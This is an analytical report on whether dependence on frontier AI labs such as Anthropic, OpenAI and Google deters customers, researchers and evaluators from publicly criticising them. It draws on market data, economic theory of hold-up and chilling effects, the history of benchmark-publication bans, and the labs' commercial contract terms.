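# How customer dependence on frontier AI labs affects public criticism and outside scrutiny

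## What customers, researchers and evaluators need from AI labs

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few other organisations can afford to train such models, so most people who want to build on them or study them have to accept a lab's terms. Businesses usually pay for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a lab's model and receive answers.

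The people who rely on labs in this way also know a good deal about what is wrong with the models. A company that sends a million requests a day will run into failures that a casual user never sees, and an outside tester may see a model months before the public does. Their dependence is therefore a concern. A party is dependent on a supplier if losing the supplier's access or goodwill would harm it more than it could easily bear. Dependence might produce a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful and useful speech or research because they fear the consequences. Customers might then criticise labs less and report fewer problems, and evaluators might publish weaker evaluations.

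### Who depends on a lab, and for what

Businesses that build on a lab's models are the largest group. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) explain in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that a startup with a coding or medical-diagnosis tool usually writes code that queries another company's model and presents the results, because building its own model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, nine in ten companies built their business around AI from the start, and nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

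The lab decides whether such a company gets API access. It also sets the price per token (the word fragments by which labs meter usage), the rate limit (how many requests a customer may send in a given time), and the date on which it retires an old model, after which every product built on that model has to move to another. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, note that a lab can also throttle a customer by slowing its service or serving others first. There are legitimate reasons to do this, such as curbing spammers, but a customer would have trouble telling a deliberate slowdown from one caused by heavy demand.

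Labs also have power over customers through pricing, access and contract terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been steering business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Once customers have used up the tokens they bought, Anthropic is strict about further discounts and OpenAI is more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. Labs can also choose which customers get to use a model before its public release, and they can change their terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days in June 2026, a rule that many companies intensely disliked.

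Labs also choose which rules to enforce, so a customer that suspects it has broken one has an extra reason not to attract attention. Anthropic estimated that customers in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a private research firm's profile of the company. The estimate does not identify these customers or show whether they know they are in breach.

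Researchers who test models through ordinary accounts need much less. Uninvited research, which is done without any agreement with the lab, requires only an account and some money for tokens. But the lab can close the account, and its rate limits restrict the size of experiments. Retiring a model also hurts researchers in a way that it doesn't hurt businesses, because nobody outside the lab can rerun experiments on it. Researchers can avoid these problems by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, since a lab can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine. However, this doesn't help researchers who want to know how a closed model such as Claude behaves.

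Invited evaluators are outside organisations that test a model under an agreement with the lab. They include nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of their work requires more than an ordinary account. They may want the model before release, a version without its usual safeguards, or the lab's records of how it trained and tested the system. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with access to internal systems and staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that the company will take embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Evaluators need the lab's permission for all of this access, and the lab may also have a redaction right, a contractual power to have material removed from the evaluator's report before publication. Unlike a customer,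 who can buy a substitute from another lab, an evaluator refused by Anthropic cannot test Anthropic's unreleased model elsewhere.

### How few suppliers there are, and what it costs to leave

Ramzanali and Rajan rely on market shares from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. By its count, Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. If so, the top three suppliers held 88 percent of the market.

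These numbers call for caution, partly because an investor compiled them and partly because they don't fit Anthropic's reported revenue. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite Menlo's figure of $37 billion for total API spending in 2025. Anthropic's 40 percent share of that would be nearly $15 billion, but its entire 2025 revenue was just under $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The share and the total are unlikely to describe the same market, and the $37 billion probably includes a good deal besides API access. The shares are also a year old, and Anthropic took in seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. It is probably safe to say that three labs hold most of the market, but the individual percentages are not very reliable.

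Some economists and investors doubt that this kind of concentration gives a lab power over its customers, since a leader that exploits them will lose them to the next better model. OpenAI's share of the market fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that rapid turnover may amount to "serial monopoly", in which each leader enjoys a monopolist's advantages for the months it is ahead. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has also voiced concern that a handful of firms could come to dominate. Turnover means that a customer that criticizes one lab has others to go to, but also that it cannot know which lab it will need next year, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

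A customer's best defence is multi-sourcing, which means keeping two or more model suppliers ready for use. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, uses models from OpenAI and other suppliers. Sacra describes companies that hold accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at which tasks, but it doesn't say how many companies do this. Evidence on switching costs (the money, time and lost quality involved in changing suppliers) also includes few numbers. Engineers have to rewrite and retest instructions they tuned to one model, and the replacement may do the job worse. A security executive told Forlini that leaving the big labs altogether for open-weight models is "trading control for responsibility." The move takes more technical skill and may mean giving up the best performance in coding or financial analysis.

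Contracts do not hold most customers in place. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Kahn reported that much of its business comes from customers who may cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. They have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, was about 900 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A ninefold rise would be expected either from delighted customers or from customers who are building more and more of their operations on a single supplier, and the figure does not distinguish between them.

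### When the supplier is also a competitor

Labs sell finished applications as well as access to models, so they compete with companies that buy from them. Anthropic markets Claude Code, a programming tool, while selling Claude to other makers of programming tools. Google builds its Gemini models into Gmail and Search.

When Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant in October 2026, it became the fourth AI giant in five months to enter the legal software market, by Ambrogi's count in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released a version of its strongest model for legal work, which it offered to both law firms and legal technology companies. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) named the legal startups Harvey and Legora as API customers that would be able to build on it. Harvey also sells to law firms, and OpenAI's startup fund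 has invested in it, so OpenAI is Harvey's supplier, part-owner and rival for clients.

A lab can gain by treating a customer badly. If it cuts off a customer whose application competes with its own, it loses a sale, as any supplier would, but it may pick up that customer's users. Ramzanali and Rajan want the law to require equal treatment for that reason, and their main example is Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Switching labs is only a partial remedy, because the new lab may seek the same users, as OpenAI does with lawyers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

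### How much labs depend on their customers

Labs also need customers, as Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 shows. (A prospectus of this kind, called an S-1, is the disclosure a US company files before it sells shares to the public.) Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). From January to September 2026, no customer exceeded 10 percent, but the top five together supplied about 25 percent, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. Anthropic told investors that it expects a limited number of customers to keep supplying a significant portion of its revenue.

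A customer of that size can probably criticize Anthropic openly, because Anthropic would lose a lot by punishing it. Large buyers have been using their position. Palazzolo reported in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* that big companies were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

Customers further down the list have much less leverage. By Rijo's figures, Anthropic had about 250 customers that brought in more than $10 million over the preceding twelve months, more than 1,900 above $1 million and more than 11,900 above $100,000. Its total revenue over those twelve months was about $35 billion, so a customer paying $10 million supplied about 0.03 percent. If that customer leaves or is cut off, Anthropic loses very little revenue, but the customer may lose its product. Labs and customers depend on each other in the market as a whole, but perhaps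 only a few dozen individual relationships are mutually dependent. An academic with a $500 research budget has no such leverage.

Anthropic's cloud partners, which McEachran names as Amazon and Google, also have leverage over it. About 48 percent of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 came through them. Both have invested billions in Anthropic, rent it computing power, and make models of their own. They can probably risk annoying Anthropic more than any other outsider can, but their financial ties to it and their competing models make them far from disinterested critics.

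### What a claim of chilling has to establish

None of this shows that anyone keeps quiet. To get from dependence to a loss for the public, four things have to hold.

1. A party depends on a lab, in the sense that losing access or goodwill would hurt it badly.
2. It believes that criticism might bring punishment.
3. It stays silent, or softens what it publishes, because of that belief.
4. The public loses information as a result.

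Each step can fail while the others hold. The Brookings Institution published Ramzanali and Wheeler's call to regulate Google and its rivals even though Google donates to Brookings, so a financial tie does not always prevent criticism, though an unrestricted donation is a mild form of dependence. The Windsurf case shows that a lab can cut off a customer and sometimes will. But Anthropic cited OpenAI's interest in Windsurf, not anything Windsurf had said, so a customer could reasonably conclude that it can criticize a lab safely as long as it avoids ties to the lab's competitors. Finally, the public loses nothing from a customer's silence if a researcher elsewhere finds and publishes the same flaw.

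The third step is the hardest to show, because criticism that customers withhold leaves no record, and no one can observe what a customer would have said if it had not needed the lab. Silence alone is weak evidence, since companies in any industry seldom criticize their suppliers publicly. The customer may have no complaint, or it may have complained privately and got the problem fixed. It may also be worried about how its own buyers would react. A firm whose product runs on Claude has good reason to keep quiet about Claude's faults, even if it is certain that Anthropic would take criticism well. In that case the public still loses the information, even though the customer does not fear the lab.

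Whether customers stay silent may also depend on the subject. Companies complain openly about price. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described corporate concern over costs as "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A customer that complains about its bill is bargaining, and labs expect that. Such complaints don't show whether the same customer would publish a safety failure.

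People who hold back criticism out of fear have little reason to say so, since that would itself be a criticism, but occasionally someone partly admits it. The person who told Forlini about customers' anger at the 30-day rule advises companies on adopting AI, and he asked for anonymity because his firm works closely with Anthropic. His request is fairly direct evidence that he saw a risk in being named. The complaint was still published, but without his name readers lost most of their means of judging how much weight to give it.

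Customers who fear retaliation, meaning worse treatment by a supplier because a party criticised it or reported a problem, can be deterred from criticising a lab even if the lab has never considered punishing anyone. A founder who puts the chance of losing access at one in a hundred may still decide against publishing a critical blog post if the loss would put the company out of business and the post would earn nothing. A threat that deters every critic never has to be carried out. If the record contains no case of a lab punishing a critic, that might be because labs tolerate criticism, or because the customers with most to lose have never criticised them.

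## Why dependence could silence critics, and when it should not

A customer that finds a fault in a frontier lab's model can publish it or keep quiet. Suppose publishing would bring the customer a benefit B, the customer thinks the lab would punish it with probability p, and punishment would mean a loss of L. Under a simple rule, the customer publishes if B is greater than p times L. The rule is crude, but the main theories of silence are mostly about what makes B, p or L large or small.

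Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping tool that runs on one lab's model, and finds that the model misreads certain invoices. Publishing this would be worth $20,000 to the company, mainly because the lab would fix the fault sooner. But the company sees a 2 percent chance that publishing would lead it to lose API access, which would cost it $3 million. The expected loss is $60,000, so the company stays silent. Now suppose it has a second supplier, tested and ready. Losing access to the first lab would cost only $300,000, which reduces the expected loss to $6,000. The company now publishes, even though the lab is no more tolerant of criticism and the chance of losing access is still 2 percent.

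The company keeps quiet if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1 in 150 when it has one supplier, or above 1 in 15 when it has two. Hardly anyone could tell whether the true chance for a given lab is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so a heavily dependent customer has to guess. The rule also equates a 2 percent chance of losing $3 million with a certain bill for $60,000. A company that would go bankrupt without its supplier would probably pay much more than $60,000 to avoid that risk, so the rule may understate how cautious small companies are.

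### What a customer stands to lose

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B values what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A lab therefore has much more power over a company whose only product runs on its model than over a bank that uses the same model to summarise meetings, even if both pay the lab the same amount.

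This doesn't explain why a customer would let itself become so dependent when several labs are competing for its business. Klein, Crawford and Alchian showed in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) how this can happen even in a competitive market. In their example, a printing press costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner breaks even. But once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then find an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting, so it could lose almost $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher nearby, it could lose almost $3,000, because its only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere.

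Economists call this hold-up, a term Klein used when he returned to the argument in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988). An AI lab's customer is in the press owner's position. It could choose freely among labs at the start, but it faces switching costs once it has built on one model. Klein and colleagues were writing about prices, but a supplier that could extract more money from a customer could presumably extract other unwelcome concessions instead, such as silence.

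They also pointed out that this kind of pressure is hard to prove. A press owner who wants more money can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs, and a publisher would struggle to show in court that these were excuses. A customer that suspects a lab of throttling it has the same difficulty.

A company can protect its ability to criticise by keeping a second supplier on standby, even if the arrangement would not otherwise be worth having. In the bookkeeping example, the second supplier lets the company gain $20,000 by publishing, at an expected cost of $6,000. The company should therefore pay at most $14,000 for the standby arrangement if its only purpose is to allow criticism, and that may not cover the engineers' time. Companies that keep two suppliers probably do so because of outages and prices, and gain the freedom to criticise as a by-product.

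### How likely punishment seems

The standard legal account of the chilling effect comes from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Its central step, quoted in Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), is that people who know their conduct is lawful must still consider that a court may wrongly find otherwise, and that possibility is enough to deter them. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it held that critics who might have to prove every factual claim in court would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone."

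Schauer was concerned with punishment by the state, and the First Amendment does not stop a private company from dropping a customer. But his reasoning about error also applies to AI labs. A researcher who tests whether a model will give dangerous answers sends requests that look much like those of someone who wants those answers. The researcher may be sure they did nothing wrong and still worry that the lab's abuse team will close their account.

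Vague rules make such errors more likely. Penney cites Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, who argued in 1974 that people risk punishment for speech near the edges of a vague criminal statute, and later legal economists who argued that people respond by overcomplying. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Factsheet Chilling Effect* (2025) lists excessive costs and disproportionate penalties alongside vagueness as deterrents to speech. A disproportionate penalty, such as closing a company's whole account over one disputed experiment, raises L.

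Penney doubts that fear of punishment explains very much. Many experiments suggest that people often don't weigh costs and benefits as the theory requires, and many people don't know what the law forbids. The effects of deterrence are "modest to negligible", according to one review of the research. Penney proposes that chilling is mainly conformity, in which people who are unsure what is acceptable follow what they take to be the norm. That may mean expressing approved views as well as withholding criticism. A startup founder might praise a lab's new model on launch day and keep quiet about its faults simply because every other founder does, and having a second supplier wouldn't change that.

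Much of the evidence against deterrence concerns criminal offenders and members of the public who have never read the relevant law. A software company whose lawyers read supplier contracts is closer to the calculating actor Schauer had in mind, and a graduate student with a personal API account is probably further away. Penney also expects threats to chill speech more when aimed at a particular person. If so, a warning email to one account holder should have more effect than a clause in the terms of service that applies to everybody.

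### Why customers leave criticism to each other

Suppose that 250 companies use the model that misreads invoices, and that each would gain $20,000 if any one of them published the fault. Publication would be worth $5 million to the group, but the company that published would face an expected cost of $60,000 and gain only $20,000, so it has no financial reason to do it. This is a free-rider problem, in which people who benefit whether or not they contribute leave it to others to contribute.

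A second supplier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A company with an expected loss of $6,000 nets $14,000 by speaking, but it gets the full $20,000 if somebody else speaks first. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the companies can't coordinate and all reason the same way, each is indifferent between speaking and waiting when there is a 30 percent chance that none of the others will speak, because waiting is then also worth $14,000 (70 percent of $20,000). The chance that nobody publishes is then about 30 percent for 250 companies, compared with 9 percent for two. So more customers knowing about a fault doesn't guarantee that the public will hear of it.

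The obvious remedy is for customers to act together. Emerson described coalition as one of four ways the weaker side of a relationship can restore the balance, because it leaves the stronger side with fewer alternatives. A lab could easily drop one bookkeeping company, but dropping all 250 at once would cost it far more. The companies could also compensate whichever of them speaks out. Split among the whole group, the original expected loss of $60,000 comes to $240 each. But somebody has to organise this, and the lab is most likely to notice the organiser.

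Some people speak out even when it hurts them. The economist Timur Kuran argued, in a paper quoted at length in the blog post *Quick Take*, that people gain something from expressing what they believe, and so lose something whenever they conceal it. This gain adds to B in the rule. It should matter more for researchers, whose standing depends partly on their candour, than for companies.

Kuran calls this concealment preference falsification. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines it as expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. People then underestimate how many others agree with them, and their silence can end suddenly. If the bookkeeping company sees several others criticise the lab and come to no harm, it may lower its estimate of p from 2 percent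 to 0.5 percent. Its expected loss then drops to $15,000, below its $20,000 gain, so it joins them even though it still has only one supplier. Its example may then persuade a more cautious company to speak too.

### What should keep criticism going

Competition between labs is the most obvious reason to doubt that dependence does much to silence critics. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a supplier's declining quality by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A customer that can credibly threaten to leave has more influence when it complains and less to fear if the supplier resents the complaint.

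But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, since a customer that can leave has less reason to help improve the product. The invented example held B at $20,000 after the second supplier arrived. If the company could send its invoices to the second model for $5,000, getting the fault fixed would be worth at most $5,000 to it. That is less than the expected loss of $6,000, so it would switch without telling anyone. The first lab would see an unexplained drop in usage, and the other 249 companies would still have their invoices misread. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave.

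A lab also has a reputation to protect. Klein and colleagues argued that businesses keep each other honest mostly through the threat of lost future business, and seldom through the courts. In their model, a firm's good name works like a bond that it forfeits if it cheats. A lab that punishes a critic could lose its other customers, who may decide that it is too risky to build on. This threat restrains the lab only if those customers find out what happened and recognise it as punishment, so it protects a famous critic whose account is closed overnight much better than an obscure one whose service gets slower. The threat also weakens if the lab's relationship with those customers is about to end anyway. For example, a lab preparing to launch its own bookkeeping tool has less reason to care about the goodwill of companies that sell bookkeeping tools.

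Many complaints never need to become public, because the customer can write to the lab instead. Suppose a private report carries no risk and is worth $15,000 to the bookkeeping company. That is slightly less than the benefit of publishing, because the lab would feel less pressure to hurry. Even with a second supplier, publishing is worth only $14,000 after the expected loss, so the company reports the problem privately. Little harm is done if the lab then corrects the model for everyone, but other users remain exposed if it only gives the company a workaround. In either case, outsiders learn nothing about how often the model fails.

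Finally, customers may say nothing critical because they like the lab, but that liking may itself come from dependence. Emerson described a process he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party in a relationship adopts values that make the stronger party's demands less painful. A founder who has built a company on Claude may come to believe sincerely that criticism of Anthropic is usually unfair. This differs from Kuran's preference falsification, because the founder is hiding nothing and would give the same answer in an anonymous survey. But the founder might have thought otherwise after building on a different model, in which case dependence has still left the public with one fewer critic.

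### Four predictions

Courts have sometimes dismissed claims of chilling effects as guesswork. According to Penney, the US Supreme Court in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) called the chilling effects of government surveillance "self-inflicted injuries" and "too speculative" to support a lawsuit. Claims that dependence silences AI labs' customers are open to the same objection unless they can be tested.

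If dependence silences critics, customers with a single supplier should criticise it less than customers with several. A fair test would compare customers that ran into the same fault and allow for the possibility that some use only one lab because they are happy with it. Hirschman argued that customers who can easily leave are less likely to complain, which would have the opposite effect. So if both groups criticised their suppliers equally little, that could mean that nobody is afraid, or that the dependent customers are afraid and the others switched without complaining.

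Vague rules should discourage criticism more than clear rules that forbid roughly the same things. What the rules forbid also matters, since a clear ban on publishing test results would silence more people than a vague request to be responsible. There is some dispute about whether vagueness makes people more cautious. Dru Stevenson, a legal scholar whom Penney quotes, argued that when people feel they can't know what a rule means, some become overcautious and others stop paying attention to it.

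If customers hold back because they fear a lab, they should criticize it more often, or at least more harshly, when they are anonymous, because the lab can't easily punish someone it can't identify. People do say different things to different audiences. In a 2014 Pew survey that Penney cites, 86 percent of respondents were willing to discuss the revelations about US government surveillance in person, but only 42 percent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. A gap between anonymous and named criticism among AI customers would not show whom they feared, because critics who give their names also risk a reaction from their own buyers, investors and employers. Some anonymous critics may be competitors with an interest in making things up. A founder who is sincerely loyal to a lab would be no more critical anonymously than by name.

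Evaluators should report more negative findings when the organization they evaluate no longer controls their access or pay. This is the most useful of the four predictions because it concerns the effect of changing dependence itself, and economists have tested it in other industries, such as auditing. If evaluators found the same number of faults whether or not the lab could cut them off, the case that dependence silences critics would be much weaker. If they found more when the lab could not cut them off, someone would still need to check that the extra findings were true, since an evaluator who can safely offend a lab may also face fewer consequences for being wrong about it.

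## What AI and cloud contracts let customers test and publish

A customer can start to assess the risk of criticising a lab by reading its contract with that lab. Consider how real contract terms would apply to an invented startup that sells contract-review software to small law firms. The startup buys access to a model that a lab advertises as good at reviewing contracts, runs it on 500 old contracts, and finds that it overlooks the limit on liability in 90 of them, or 18 percent. The startup wants to publish this result and name the model.

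Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* were still dated June 17, 2025 on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. The OpenAI wording quoted below comes from OpenAI's standard May 2025 agreement, which it replaced on January 1, 2026. The clauses that matter here have probably changed little. ConductAtlas's summary of the new rules on suspension and arbitration closely resembles the old rules. OpenAI's edition for US government agencies, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, also repeats the May 2025 clauses on competing models, reverse engineering and publicity word for word.

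### Running the test

OpenAI and Google both have competing-use clauses, which forbid customers to use a model to build certain rival products or models. OpenAI's fairly narrow clause bars customers from using outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", but they may train a model to sort or classify data if they keep it to themselves. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API had a similar ban on developing competing models. Neither clause affects the startup, because it is only counting mistakes.

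Anthropic's clause is broader. Without its approval, customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", and training a rival model is one example. Anthropic now sells a legal product, so, read literally, the clause might prohibit the startup's whole business. Anthropic can hardly intend that, since the same terms invite customers to build products on Claude, and it sells access to many companies whose coding tools compete with its own. But the startup then depends on Anthropic reading the clause generously, which makes it uncomfortable to publish a critical test.

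The bans on reverse engineering should not be a problem for the startup either, because reviewing contracts is something the labs sell their models to do. OpenAI's ban covers attempts to discover a model's "underlying components", including attacks that try to reconstruct the model from its answers. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services and doesn't define either term. A test that tried to recover the hidden instructions a lab gives its model would be harder to defend, and under Anthropic's wording it would be largely up to Anthropic whether to object.

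OpenAI also forbids customers to get around usage limits, for example by spreading a large experiment over several accounts, or to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Neither ban is among the restrictions in OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms*, from November 2023. The ban on bypassing safeguards matters much more to safety researchers, who often need to test whether a safeguard can be bypassed, than to a company testing how well a model reviews contracts.

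### Publishing the results

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms don't forbid customers to publish test results. Both companies give customers ownership of the model's outputs, so the startup can publish the answers in which the model missed a clause. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which the 2025 agreement incorporates, OpenAI says it welcomes research on its API, especially work that helps people understand weaknesses, safety problems and bias.

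The policy has some awkward exceptions, though they don't affect a test of how well a model reviews contracts. When a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users", and it doesn't say what those actions are. OpenAI also tells people who post outputs on social media not to share anything that may offend others, which would be difficult for a critic who wants to show that a model produces racist text. It lists red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the research it wants to see. But the 2025 agreement prevails over any policy that conflicts with it, so a researcher could not safely rely on that invitation to bypass a safeguard.

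The startup needs to be more careful with anything the lab tells it privately. Suppose a support engineer emailed that the lab already knew about the missed clauses and hoped to fix the problem in the next version. Under both contracts, information is confidential if the lab marks it as such or if the startup should reasonably understand that it is, so the startup should probably leave out the email. It can still publish its own measurements, because both labs exclude information a customer develops independently. If the startup breached OpenAI's confidentiality clause, OpenAI could seek a court order and claim both direct and indirect losses, normally up to a year's fees.

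The same general test applies to unreleased features. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* both have sections on beta services, which limit the labs' liability but add no rule about confidentiality. A customer can probably publish tests of a preview open to anyone, but probably not of one the lab showed it privately. If a lab offers a preview to 200 customers and doesn't mention confidentiality, those customers have to ask or guess whether they can publish. Anthropic may attach further terms to its restricted-access programmes, as labs do in their agreements with evaluators.

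OpenAI's publicity clause is probably the most restrictive part of either contract for this startup. Without written permission, neither side may "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" or about the agreement. The startup could publish the 18 percent figure, but it could not safely add that it pays OpenAI $10,000 a month, reported the problem in March and got no reply. Those details would help readers judge whether to believe the startup. Companies routinely say which models they use, so OpenAI must either give permission freely or overlook most breaches, but it could still enforce the clause against a critic.

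Anthropic has no such restriction. It may name customers in its marketing unless they opt out, and customers agree to "consider in good faith" any request for a favourable quotation from an executive. Google lets customers under its public-sector cloud agreement say publicly that they are customers. Leaving OpenAI would also help the startup, since the publicity clause ends with the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's confidentiality clause still applies after a customer leaves.

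Google's cloud terms include a clause that limits publishing test results about its products. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes the wording. Customers may run benchmarks, but a customer who wants to publish the results must get Google's "prior written consent", provide everything needed to repeat the test, and let Google test the customer's products and publish what it finds. Customers also need consent to run any test on behalf of a large rival cloud company. The post is undated and concerns two databases, but it places the clause among the general service terms, so the clause may also cover a startup that buys Gemini through Google Cloud, depending on the current version. If this wording applied, Google could block publication by not answering the request for consent.

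### How bans on publishing benchmarks began

In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a benchmark that timed several database systems on the same queries. Oracle's performed badly. By the usual account, its chief executive, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's head of department and demanded that the university fire him. DeWitt kept his job, but Oracle changed its licence to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which people in the industry still call DeWitt clauses.

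Researchers responded by leaving out product names. DeWitt co-wrote *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2009), which compared Hadoop, an open-source data-processing system, with two commercial databases. It named Vertica, which another co-author had co-founded, but called the other database "DBMS-X", presumably because of its licence. The paper reported how fast DBMS-X was, but readers could not tell whether they were using it. These pseudonyms are unusually good evidence that a contract term changed what people published. Papers about language models, in contrast, routinely name GPT and Claude.

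The best-known court case concerned Network Associates, an American maker of antivirus and firewall software. It told customers, on its disks and its website, that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. When the magazine *Network World* compared several firewalls in 1999, the company cited this ban and demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued, and in January 2003 a state court ordered Network Associates to stop using the wording.

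The court found Network Associates' wording deceptive because it listed the ban among "rules and regulations", which could have led customers to think that the law imposed it. The court did not decide whether a supplier may forbid benchmarks in a plainly worded contract, so most DeWitt clauses survived the case. But Congress later voided some contract terms that stop customers from reviewing products.

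Cloud and data companies have since moved towards reciprocal clauses, which allow publication on conditions. By 2021 Amazon let its cloud customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed enough for others to repeat the test and agreed that Amazon could test their products in return. Microsoft required companies that competed with Azure, its cloud platform, to waive their own restrictions on benchmarking. Databricks, which sells data-processing software, adopted a reciprocal clause in 2021 and urged its rivals to do the same. These terms place almost no burden on a university, since it has no product to test. A startup with one product might hesitate to let Amazon test it and publish the results.

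### What a lab could do in response

Even if the startup breaks no rule, its contract may not protect it once the test is public. The standard terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | At any time, with 30 days' notice | Not during a fixed term, but it may decline to renew |
| Suspending a customer for a breach | If Anthropic "reasonably believes" there is one | If the customer breaks the agreement or a policy |
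| Warning before a suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, but none if necessary |
| Raising published prices | 30 days after posting, or sooner with direct notice | 14 days after posting |
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material, otherwise at once |
| Settling disputes | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration |

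Anthropic could give the startup notice that it was ending the contract the day after the test appeared, without accusing it of anything. OpenAI would have to show a material breach and allow 30 days to fix it, so a customer that has just signed for a year is better protected than one whose contract ends next month. But if the startup had promised to spend $240,000 over a fixed term and had paid $100,000 when OpenAI ended the contract for a breach, it would immediately owe the other $140,000.

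Suspension is faster than termination. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, is breaking the usage rules. Someone at one of the law firms could give Anthropic grounds by breaking them. A company with thousands of users can hardly be sure that all of them follow the rules, so a lab that wanted an excuse to suspend it could probably find one. Anthropic may also suspend access when serving a customer would become materially more expensive for legal or other reasons.

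OpenAI has widened its power to suspend customers. In 2023, suspending a customer for breaking its policies required "repeated or material violations", but by 2025 any violation was enough. The US government gets better terms. Under the April 2026 edition of those terms, OpenAI may suspend an agency only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. It must also keep providing the service during a contract dispute. A large enough customer can evidently obtain protections that would also make it safer to criticise the lab. The largest private customers negotiate their own contracts too, so the standard terms are a poor guide to what a bank, for example, has agreed, and the negotiated contracts are rarely public.

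Raising published prices is a poor way to punish a critic because every other customer pays more too. Discounts are easier to target. If a customer reduces its minimum spending commitment, OpenAI may reduce or remove the customer's discount. A startup that moves half its work to a second supplier to speak more freely might pay more for the half it keeps with OpenAI, on top of the engineering costs of moving. Either lab could also add a ban on publishing benchmarks with about a month's notice. OpenAI treats continued use as acceptance of new terms, though its customers with signed order forms would mostly keep their old ones.

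If the startup thinks Anthropic has punished it for the test and wants to challenge the decision, it must first spend 45 days trying to settle the matter informally, by which time a 30-day termination notice will have run out. It could ask a court for an urgent order to restore access, since Anthropic's terms let either side seek one. The exception for court orders in OpenAI's agreement covers misuse of the service and infringement of intellectual property, which are complaints that OpenAI, rather than a suspended customer, would be likely to bring.

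Neither lab allows class actions, so customers who are afraid to complain alone can't bring a case as a group, though OpenAI lets an arbitrator hear similar claims in batches when the same lawyers represent at least 25 claimants. Arbitration is usually private, so even if a customer proved retaliation, there might be no public record of it.

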